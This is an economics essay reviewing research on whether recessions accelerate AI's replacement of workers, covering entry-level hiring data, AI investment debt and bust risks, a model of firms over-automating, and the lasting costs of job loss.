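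AI could also displace many people without a recession. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models three scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. In the extreme one, it performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed while GDP grows by 15 percent a year. These aren't forecasts, but the comparison with past recessions doesn't account for such rapid change. Routine jobs disappeared over decades, slowly enough for employers to put off cuts until business was bad. If AI improved as fast as in the extreme scenario, firms might cut jobs without waiting for a downturn.

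## Whether firms under pressure already use AI in place of staff

Gopinath and Tasci based their forecasts largely on how firms treated staff in earlier downturns. A German survey from the summer of 2026 provides more direct evidence, because managers answered questions about their sales and AI in the same questionnaire. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) analyze the answers of 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes IT companies, media agencies and tax consultants. In an earlier round of the survey, 73 percent of respondents were chief executives or board members.

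The managers estimated how the availability of AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Nearly two-thirds expected no effect, and most of the others expected to hire fewer people. For entry-level jobs, meaning a person's first job in a field, 31.3 percent expected to hire fewer people and 5.5 percent expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 24.9 percent expected to hire fewer and 10.1 percent expected to hire more.

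### Hiring plans when sales fall

Rost and Stephany counted a firm as shrinking if its revenue had fallen in the latest quarter and its manager expected another fall in the next. They counted it as growing if its revenue had risen and its manager expected another rise, and they put all other firms in a middle group.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Shrinking firms | Middle group |
|---|---|---|
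| Fewer entry-level hires | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Substantially fewer entry-level hires | 15.5% | 5.6% |
| Fewer experienced hires | 41.0% | 22.6% |
| Substantially fewer experienced hires | 10.1% | 3.6% |

The estimated gap for entry-level hiring is 13 points, but with only about 130 shrinking firms, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and differences in industry and firm size do not account for the pattern. Managers in the middle group were more likely to expect cuts in entry-level hiring than in experienced hiring, while managers of shrinking firms expected both about equally often. If firms behave this way in a recession, experience will protect job seekers less than it does now.

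This part of the survey is descriptive. Rost and Stephany did not plan the comparison in advance, and shrinking firms may differ from others in ways unrelated to sales. A manager who has to hire fewer people anyway may also attribute some of the cut to AI. The answers count firms rather than jobs, and they are expectations about hiring, so they do not show what firms will do or whether they will dismiss anyone.

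The growing firms fit the recession theory less well. Among them, 49 percent expected AI to have no effect on entry-level hiring and 11.3 percent expected to hire more, which leaves about 40 percent expecting to hire fewer, almost the same share as among shrinking firms. Falling sales may therefore be only one of several reasons firms reconsider whom they need. A growing firm also has to decide how to handle extra work, and it has more money to spend on AI.

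In an experiment, the survey also asked managers to imagine that their firm needed more long-term capacity, either for standardized entry-level tasks such as data maintenance or for entry-level tasks requiring judgment. They rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was about 3.2 for standardized tasks and about half a point lower for tasks requiring judgment. Managers could also answer "We already do this", which 7.6 percent chose for standardized tasks and 4.8 percent for tasks requiring judgment. So a small minority of firms, by their own account, already use AI instead of hiring, even without a slump.

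### Germany's weak economy

AI spread in Germany while the economy was weak. Melanie Arntz, Michele Dinelli and Oliver Schlenker studied the results for the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency. According to their paper, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), full-time employment growth since 2022 has been higher overall in occupations with high AI exposure than in those with less. The gap was almost 6 percentage points for people aged 30 to 39 and about 5 points for those aged 40 to 64.

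Among people aged 20 to 29, by contrast, employment fell by 1.2 points more in highly exposed occupations. The link between exposure and job losses in this group is not statistically significant, but it has grown stronger over time. The effect of the weak economy is much clearer. Young people's employment in occupations in struggling sectors fell by 4.2 percent between 2022 and 2025. Schlenker concludes that economic weakness caused most of the decline and that AI probably played a minor part.

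This analysis treats AI and the weak economy as separate influences, but in the theory that recessions speed up automation, they work together. If the theory is right, the jobs most exposed to AI should have done worst in the sectors with the weakest business. One of the IAB results hints that they did. In German manufacturing, which has struggled for several years, young people's employment did worse where AI exposure was higher. But the same was true of occupations that do not usually require a degree, and a factory with fewer orders may stop hiring young office staff without giving AI any of their work.

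The IAB data end in 2025, but Rost and Stephany's managers were looking ahead to 2028, so the managers could be right about a change that has barely begun. The Ifo Institute in Munich already sees a first effect of AI on people starting their careers, according to the news report *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz*.

### American payrolls in an expansion

The United States has not had a recession since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American data can therefore show whether firms replace people with AI in ordinary times, but not how much more they would do so in a recession.

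*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer workers of this age than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

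Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment at all ages grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent overall, so AI has not displaced workers on a large scale. But the gap for young workers, which was 15 percent in July 2025, is widening. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

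Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the study's best sign that AI is replacing workers, since a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously follow that division.

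Government records show a similar decline. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau compared industries within states. After adjusting for other factors, he found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the 20 percent of industries most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. This was again mainly because firms hired less.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. The two groups projected white-collar employment forward from its 2005 to 2019 growth trend and found that the country now has 1.5 million fewer such jobs than that trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

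The 700,000 jobs were lost outright. The other 800,000 or so are a shortfall from a trend that includes the Great Recession and the long recovery after it, and a different starting year would change the size of that shortfall. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

### Other explanations for the missing hires

Some of the decline in AI-exposed jobs started too early for AI to have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that college graduates going into exposed jobs took longer to find their first job from 2022 on, starting months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that exposed and less exposed occupations diverged around the pandemic, but say that exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since dropped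 below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can help with are also easy to do from home, and beginners may be harder to train remotely. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. On its own, a large difference in AI exposure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and an equally large difference in exposure to remote work predicted about the same. When they analysed the two together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

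This does not rule out AI as a cause. When two influences nearly always occur together, a statistical model tends to attribute the effect to whichever is measured better. AI exposure only roughly indicates what employers use AI for, whereas Lambert and Schindler could also check their result against actual remote work. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they control for remote work but shrinks when they control for education. They also note that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They seem right not to present their results as an estimate of what AI has caused.

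Unemployment figures give less support to the idea that AI is hurting young people. Fairlie and Wu (2026), cited by Rost and Stephany, found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. Graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so their unemployment would probably have risen more if AI were the main cause.

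But a graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed. The payroll studies would show a lost programming job, while the unemployment rate would not change. The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less than they appear to, and AI may be reducing some kinds of entry-level hiring without leaving many more young people out of work.

### Fewer hires and more layoffs

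A firm that needs fewer staff because of AI can shrink by hiring less in normal times, but may also have to dismiss people in a recession, when fewer workers leave because other jobs are scarce. Suppose AI lets an insurer with 100 clerks manage with 90. If 15 clerks leave in a normal year, it can hire 5 and dismiss nobody. If only 6 leave in a recession, it has to dismiss 4 even if it hires nobody.

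Dismissing staff is expensive, so a firm that does it is either confident that it can manage with fewer people or short of money. Leaving a post empty costs little, and the firm can still fill it next year, so it may hold off hiring just because it suspects that AI will soon be able to do the job. A fall in hiring is therefore an early but ambiguous sign that AI is replacing staff, because firms also stop hiring when interest rates rise or orders look uncertain.

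A hiring slump shows up particularly quickly in headcounts of young workers. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was under 22 when ChatGPT came out. The number of them in work therefore depends almost entirely on recent hiring, whereas the number of 45-year-old accountants depends on decades of it. This may partly explain why experienced workers show no gap so far. Even if firms had cut hiring equally at all ages, the effect would have appeared first among the young.

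Public attention is likely to lag too. A layoff happens on a known date to identifiable people, many of whom claim unemployment benefits. Recent graduates often do not qualify for benefits, so those whom firms never hire may not appear in the claims figures.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys suggest that most firms were not using AI in 2025. Andrea Egger's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* cites figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The share of firms using AI rose from 9 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. In 2025, 52 percent of large firms used AI, compared with about 17 percent of small ones. Because large firms employ so many people, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably well above 20 percent.

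The German figures are similar. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), from the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), draws on a 2025 survey of workplaces. Of those surveyed, 24 percent used generative AI (which produces text, images or computer code), another 9 percent planned to, and 67 percent had no plans to.

These rates make the earliest American job losses hard to blame on AI. Tucker found that hiring in exposed industries dropped right after ChatGPT appeared, and that white-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023. If only about 9 percent of firms were using AI in 2023, few could have replaced staff with it by then. Some may have hired less because they expected AI to do more of the work, but rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are likelier causes of the first drop. The further widening of the gap since 2025 fits the spread of AI better.

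Neither set of figures separates firms by whether their sales are rising or falling. The closest evidence is from Germany, where larger, more productive and younger firms are more likely to use new technologies such as generative AI. One would generally not expect these firms to be in trouble. This is consistent with the older evidence from Anzoategui and colleagues that technology spreads more slowly when business is bad.

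In a recession, the large firms that already use AI could cut staff soonest. This is consistent with managers' expectations in Germany, where 43 percent of information-economy firms with at least 100 employees expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies have reasons to misstate AI's role in layoffs. They may exaggerate it because investors would rather hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that the company has lost customers, or play it down if they are worried about public anger. Some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI projects, or because they expect AI to do the work later. Those layoffs are connected with AI, but AI has not yet taken over anyone's work.

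Suppose a software company lays off 200 of its 1,000 customer service agents and says that AI now answers their calls. An outsider could check this claim by looking for the following evidence.

| What to check | If AI replaced the agents | If AI is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls before the layoffs | AI was already handling a large share | The company was still testing it |
| Who lost their jobs | Mainly agents who took simple calls | Staff in many departments, including ones with little use for AI |
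| Number of calls afterward | About the same | Down along with sales |
| Later hiring | The posts stay empty | The company refills them, perhaps abroad or with contractors |
| Rivals with similar sales but little AI | They keep more agents | They cut about as many |

The number of calls is the hardest measure to interpret in a recession, because it would fall whether or not AI had replaced anyone. Calls per agent would also be inconclusive. They would rise if AI took over some of the work and the company included AI-handled calls in the total, but also if the company cut agents it had not needed. The share of calls that AI resolves without help is more informative, but the company would have to publish it or let someone inspect its records.

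Payroll data can be used to check layoff announcements in aggregate. If AI were causing many layoffs, more people should have been leaving exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and that experienced workers have no comparable gap. So layoffs blamed on AI do not seem to have been numerous enough to change overall employment by June 2026, though AI may have caused some of them. The sample includes only firms that stayed in business, so it would miss jobs lost at companies that closed.

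The German survey is also useful here because its managers were answering researchers, not investors. Managers of shrinking firms might still prefer to blame AI for hiring cuts caused by weak sales. But about 40 percent of managers at growing firms, who had no such reason to blame AI, also expected it to reduce entry-level hiring, so their answers are hard to dismiss as an excuse.

### Whether substitution needs a recession

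The clearest evidence comes from freelancers, because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone or paying severance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs there had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. The American economy was growing at the time. The effects were small, but they appeared quickly, before most firms had adopted AI.

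Entry-level hiring comes next, since a firm can leave a post empty almost as easily as it can drop a freelancer. The 19 percent gap among young Americans opened and widened during an expansion, so if AI explains even part of it, substitution at entry level does not need a recession either. Such losses can become large over several years, but a firm can shrink this way only as fast as people leave.

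A recession could matter most for experienced employees. Their employment has held up in occupations exposed to AI in both Germany and the United States. One explanation is that AI cannot yet do enough of their work. Gopinath's is that firms could already manage with fewer of them but will keep them until business turns bad. Under either explanation, headcounts would stay steady during an expansion. Shrinking German firms expected to cut experienced hiring almost as often as entry-level hiring, which fits Gopinath's explanation. But this is weak evidence, because it concerns future hires and the managers could have been thinking mainly of their sales.

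Researchers could study this without waiting for a national recession, because some firms lose a large customer or contract even in a boom. They could compare firms that had already adopted AI with similar firms that had not, and see which group dismissed more of its experienced staff after an equal fall in sales. If the firms with AI cut more of the jobs that AI can do, and still had not refilled them once sales recovered, that would be much better evidence for the recession theory than anything available for 2025 or 2026. If both groups cut and rehired at similar rates, the theory would be much less convincing for the AI now in use.

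## Downturns that AI itself could cause

AI could itself cause a recession, though the theory that firms automate in recessions usually takes the downturn as given. If AI earned too little and investors stopped paying for data centers, the people who build and equip them would lose work, and falling share prices could spread the damage. Economists in the Financial Times and Booth School poll thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. AI could also cause a recession by replacing so many workers, faster than they could find other jobs, that consumer spending fell.

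### The money behind the AI boom

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures that Lichtenberg reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026). This kind of borrowing made up about 31 percent of this year's bond issues by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

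Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have made even larger commitments that do not count as debt. They have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, such as contracts to pay for a service whether or not they use it, and guarantees to cover the loss if equipment ends up worth less than an agreed amount. The European Central Bank, which also counted Anthropic and used a different method, arrived at more than $4 trillion, as Lichtenberg reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). These totals are not estimates of possible losses. The Fed's figure adds up future payments without discounting them, so it is not comparable with debt.

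The stock market also depends heavily on AI. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan analysis that traced about two-thirds of the S&P 500's rise since early 2024 to 42 AI-related companies.

Some of the demand behind those share prices comes from within the industry. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for any AI. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, estimates such circular financing at more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. If outside customers spend less than expected, the chipmaker could lose both its sales and the value of its investment.

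### From falling share prices to lost jobs

The most direct damage from a fall in share prices would come from cancelled construction. If AI companies could no longer borrow cheaply or sell shares at high prices, they would build fewer data centers, and builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work. If half of the $680 billion in borrowing disappeared and spending fell by the same amount, demand would drop by $340 billion, or about 1 percent of US GDP. US output would fall by less, because many of the chips are imported.

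Shareholders would also spend less. The IMF warned in 2025 that a large fall in asset prices could reduce wealth and consumption (Grace-Curran, 2025, *IMF flags tech boom, repricing threats rising*). The model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) assumes that rich households spend about one cent less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $100 billion a year. At three cents, the reduction would be $300 billion, almost as much as the cancelled construction.

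The effect on lending is the hardest to estimate. The Fed says the largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-center developers, utilities and related borrowers. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. If these lenders took losses, they might lend less to everyone, including firms with no connection to AI. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that selloffs can be worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides".

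### Debt in earlier busts

A technology can change the world and still ruin its investors, as NPR illustrates with the railroads, drawing on the economist Charles Kindleberger's history of financial crises. How much a bust hurts everyone else depends largely on debt. Investors who bought shares with savings lose their own money, but when investors who borrowed cannot repay their loans, their lenders lose money too.

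| Boom | Role of debt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, until 1873 | Railroads sold bonds to pay for track, and a major bank that financed them failed | A panic and a contraction that lasted 65 months by NBER's dating |
| Dot-com, until 2000 | Smaller, since many internet companies raised money by selling shares | An eight-month recession, with unemployment peaking at 6.3 percent |
| Housing, until 2007 | Households borrowed to buy homes, and banks held many of the loans, some of them off their books | A financial crisis and an 18-month recession, with unemployment peaking at 10 percent |

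The AI boom began more like the dot-com boom and is becoming more like the others. According to *美联储重磅报告*, 樊's (2026) summary of the Fed's report, the largest companies paid for much of the construction out of their own strong cash flow, at least until this year. A repeat of 2008 is less likely because American households have little debt relative to GDP by historical standards, and banks' capital, which absorbs losses, is near a record high. But the Fed also found that hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since its data began in 2013.

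The ECB's comparison with 2008 concerns debt that is hard to see. In December 2007, Citigroup had to add $49 billion of assets to its balance sheet from separate investment vehicles it had set up. Today, a technology company can promise to rent a data center that someone else owns, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 percent, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, companies record a lease only when they start using what they have rented. So if technology companies' profits disappoint, the debt would appear in their accounts gradually, as the buildings open.

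AI chips also lose their value much sooner than railroad track. One of the ECB's concerns is loans that outlast the assets they paid for. On this evidence, a bust today would probably do more financial damage than the dot-com bust but less than the housing bust. The likely damage will increase if borrowing keeps growing at its recent pace.

### The price of AI after a bust

Greg Rosalsky, who wrote the NPR article, calls the worst case a "double whammy" because investors lose their money and workers lose their jobs. In this scenario, AI companies compete so fiercely on price that they cannot earn the profits investors expect. Their shares collapse and a recession follows. Other firms then need to cut costs, so they replace workers with the cheap AI.

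Rosalsky does not predict this. He says he is skeptical of sweeping claims about AI and that nobody knows whether AI will earn enough, whether a bust would cause a painful recession, or whether firms would automate as he says they did in earlier recessions. A downturn could also leave firms with less money to spend on AI, and AI might be better at helping workers than at replacing them.

Whether AI replaces many workers after the bust would depend partly on what caused it. If prices collapsed while firms were using more and more AI, the technology could still replace many people. If the bust came because customers had tried AI and found it not worth paying for, there would be less reason to expect widespread automation afterward.

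Data centers would still be usable after their owners went bankrupt, and this could make AI cheaper. Suppose a $10 billion data center needs $2.5 billion a year to repay its lenders and $1 billion for electricity, staff and repairs. If it earns only $2 billion, the owner defaults. A new owner who buys it for $3 billion might need $750 million a year to recover the purchase price. With the same $1 billion in running costs, the new owner could break even on $1.75 billion a year. That is half of what the first owner needed, so the new owner could charge half of what the first owner would have had to charge for the same computing.

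That would last only until the chips needed replacing. If construction had stopped in the meantime, a shortage could push prices up again. Prices could also rise immediately if AI developers had been using investors' money to sell below cost, or if so many failed that the survivors faced little competition. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show that such market power could lower displaced workers' real wages twice, first when AI is cheap and again when its price rises.

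A higher price may not change many firms' decision to automate. With the low installation cost assumed earlier, automating in a slump would remain worthwhile for the distributor unless its running cost of $100,000 a year more than tripled. A provider's sudden failure might worry managers more, because the distributor would have to move its orders to another system and test it when it had already dismissed the clerks who used to handle them.

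Cheaper AI may raise unemployment less than expensive AI does. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost as much as a person. With cheaper AI, firms laid some people off but also expanded, which created openings for people as well. At equal cost, firms laid nobody off, and people lost out only in hiring.

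The result depends on firms being able to sell more. Cheap AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when lower prices brought in few extra customers, and by 23.7 points when Fofanah stopped firms from adding any positions. Firms in a recession would probably find it harder to expand. The simulation keeps wages fixed and gives firms an almost endless supply of AI applicants, so these figures are a poor guide to a real economy.

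### When displaced workers spend less

AI could also cause a downturn by succeeding at replacing workers. A firm that replaces a worker saves a wage, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the gap between what a firm saves and its own share of the lost sales.

In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks, α, to automate. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of AI. The displaced worker recovers part of the lost income from a new job or benefits and spends less on the industry's products, which reduces the industry's revenue by ℓ. All firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N. Each further task is also harder to hand over to AI, at a cost of kα for the next one. A firm therefore automates until

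s − ℓ/N = kα

If the firms could choose together, they would count the whole loss and stop sooner, when

s − ℓ = kα

In an example with illustrative values from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, seven firms pay $50,000 per worker, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task saves $35,000 and reduces the industry's revenue by $17,500, but the firm that automates loses only $2,500 of that revenue. If k is also $50,000, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although the firms would earn the most together by automating 35 percent.

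The table shows how one firm's profit changes, per original worker, compared with no automation anywhere.

| Choice of this firm | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Automate 35% | +$3,060 | −$1,440 |
| Automate 65% | +$5,310 | +$810 |

The firm earns more by automating 65 percent, whatever the others do. Managers who know exactly what will happen still face the same choice. An agreement to stop at 35 percent would be fragile, since every member would gain by breaking it and rivals could not easily check how much each had automated. The problem gets worse with more competitors, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost revenue. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop at 35 percent.

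A tax on each automated task can correct this by charging the firm for the revenue its rivals lose. In this example the tax is $15,000, which is the total lost revenue of $17,500 minus the $2,500 the firm already bears. After the tax, automating a task gains the firm $17,500 before the cost of handing the task over, and the firm stops automating at 35 percent. In the model, a tax on profits would not have this effect, because it would take the same share of profit from every option and so leave the most profitable option unchanged. A real government would also have to measure automated tasks, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid the tax.

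### Assumptions and replies

The model leaves out much of what turns lost spending into a recession. In its basic version, firms make and sell the same quantity no matter how many workers they replace, so the lost spending only lowers prices. Lower revenue never leads to further layoffs. The model can therefore explain why firms might automate too much, but not why production would fall.

Lower prices also partly answer the argument, because people who keep their jobs can buy more with the same pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, and they acknowledge that this understates what consumers gain when AI raises output. But such AI also gives firms another reason to automate, because they hope to take customers from their rivals, even though none gains market share when all of them automate. The tax would have to be higher to counter this added incentive.

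A stronger reply is that displaced workers could find new jobs. If they recovered 80 percent of their income instead of 30 percent, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them collectively would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 9. Equally well-paid work would close the gap, and better-paid work would lead firms to automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

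The damage also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, because slow adoption gives displaced workers longer to find other jobs. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that electricity could power factories in 1882 and computers could simplify many tasks in the 1950s, yet neither affected productivity statistics for decades. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace at most 15 million Americans over a decade, or up to 1.5 million a year on average. If each lost 70 percent of a $50,000 income, each year's group would lose about $53 billion, or less than 0.2 percent of GDP. If AI displaced five million workers in one recession, they would lose $175 billion, on top of the damage a recession usually causes.

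The result also depends on what owners do with their extra profit. The basic model assumes that they spend none of it on the industry's products. If owners in the seven-firm example spent half of it on those products, the same share that workers spend of their wages, the problem would shrink only slightly. Each firm would automate about 61 percent of its tasks instead of 65, while the best rate for the firms together would still be 35 percent. Owners are usually richer than workers and save more. Those savings can fund investment, such as new data centers, which also employs people, but the model doesn't include investment.

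It also has no central bank. Fornaro and Wolf include both, and find that the same wave of automation can lead to a slump or a boom. In their numerical example, automation raises capital owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent and could eventually raise output by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, workers' lost spending outweighs the gain, firms invest less than they could, and output ends up about 7 percent lower than it started. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by the full 10 percent.

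This is the best reply to the idea that AI must destroy its own customers, but a central bank could face two problems. Automation reduces firms' demand for labor, so full employment requires lower real wages at first. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must tolerate some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, where central banks can do little. Fornaro and Wolf describe their numbers as highly speculative and do not predict a slump.

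In their full-employment case, heavy investment supports demand in the early years, when workers are spending less. A collapse in AI investment would remove some of that support. The two kinds of downturn could therefore reinforce each other, particularly if price competition had ruined investors in AI while other firms were still using the technology to replace staff.

### Who would lose work first

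In an ordinary American recession, factory and construction workers are among the first to lose their jobs. An AI investment bust would also affect construction early, but mainly the crews building data centers and power supplies. Well-paid engineers and sales staff at AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers would be at risk at the same time. Office workers elsewhere would follow if credit tightened or their employers began cutting costs. Employers might replace some of these office workers with AI only months after AI companies had laid off programmers because AI did not make enough money.

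If AI replaced workers so quickly that spending fell, office workers would lose their jobs first, while their employers' sales were still healthy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are adopting AI at once. Entry-level workers might be affected first. Waiters, shop assistants and builders, whose work AI can barely do, would lose jobs later, as the displaced office workers cut back on spending.

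Economic statistics could help distinguish an investment bust from a downturn caused by displacement. In an investment bust, share prices and construction orders would drop before employment did. In a displacement downturn, jobs would disappear while productivity, and possibly inflation, rose quickly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also expect that profits would fall during mass layoffs, although cheaper technology normally raises them. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

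## What a burst of job loss does to workers, and which policies soften it

Even if a recession only brings forward job losses that would have happened within ten years anyway, it can leave workers much worse off. An insurer that needs two fewer clerks each year can usually wait for two to retire or leave. One that cuts 20 at once has to dismiss most of them, and they must look for work alongside everyone else who has lost a job in the recession.

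### The queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this problem by holding the total amount of automation fixed and changing only its speed. AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve:

yearly growth in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation that has happened so far, and κ sets the speed. Automation is fastest when a reaches 50 percent. With κ at 0.30, a takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and 2.6 percent of the workforce loses work to AI each year at the peak. With κ at 1, the same rise takes 4.4 years, and the peak is 8.75 percent a year. In both cases, AI eventually displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce.

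Displaced workers need training or other help to move into a new job, and only so many can complete the move in a year:

moves completed per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

U is the number of people waiting and Z is the system's capacity. The 1.26, from federal training records, means people would take about nine and a half months on average to get a new job if there were no queue. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. If 1 percent of the workforce is waiting, the average time to a new job is about 12 months. If the queue stays at 5 percent, the average is about 25 months, and at 10 percent, almost four years.

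Sometimes a waiting worker also gets a chance to leave the labor force, for example on disability benefits or a pension, and takes it if it is worth more than continuing to wait. A longer queue makes waiting less attractive because the new job is further away. A rush of people into the sectors that are still hiring also makes waiting less attractive, because it pushes down wages there.

On the slow path, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force permanently, compared with 26.0 percent on the fast path. That is about 2.5 and 8.2 percent of the whole workforce, respectively. With half the capacity, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast path.

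These results come from a calibrated model, not observations. Levy Yeyati chose the model's parameters so that the slow path would produce 8 percent, an estimate from a 2024 government survey that cannot show whether people left for good. Nobody has measured the capacity Z, so its values in the model are hypothetical.

The model also doesn't include a recession. Adoption follows a smooth curve, and other sectors' demand for workers never drops. In a recession, those sectors would hire less too, so the model probably understates the harm from a burst of a given size.

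But the burst might be smaller than the ones in the model. By the earlier calculation from Goldman Sachs's forecast, a recession might bring forward five million job losses, or about 3 percent of the workforce. If five million people joined an empty queue at once, the average wait would start at about 18 months. In a recession, though, the queue would already include people laid off for other reasons. According to official figures in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), about 15 million Americans lost jobs in layoffs between 2007 and 2009. Layoffs unrelated to AI might therefore be the main reason people displaced by AI face a long wait.

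Faster automation also brings its benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati estimates that these benefits outweigh the extra losses from the fast path if full adoption raises labor productivity by at least a further 7.2 percent. That threshold counts the free time of people who stop working as a partial benefit, and it rises to 12.0 percent if only output counts. The paper compares these thresholds with gains of about 4 and 9 percent, based on OECD estimates, so the case for slowing down depends heavily on which estimate is right.

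The model provides a clearer reason to avoid automating at the peak. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs the other people in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, because they wait longer or give up. Displacing that worker five years later costs them 0.46 years. The employer bears none of this loss, so it may automate at the peak even when society would gain from a delay.

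### Lasting losses after a layoff

Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study how job loss affects earnings. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and compared those who lost their jobs when the firm cut at least 30 percent of its staff with similar men who kept theirs.

| Earnings lost | Layoff in an expansion | Layoff in a recession |
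|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15–20% |

Most people who lose a job find another, so the lasting loss comes mainly from lower wages or shorter hours. The present value of that loss over 20 years is 1.4 times pre-layoff annual earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 times if it was above 8 percent. For a clerk earning $50,000, that is $70,000 or $140,000. If a deep recession brings forward a layoff that would otherwise have come a few years later, in a good year, it could therefore double the clerk's loss.

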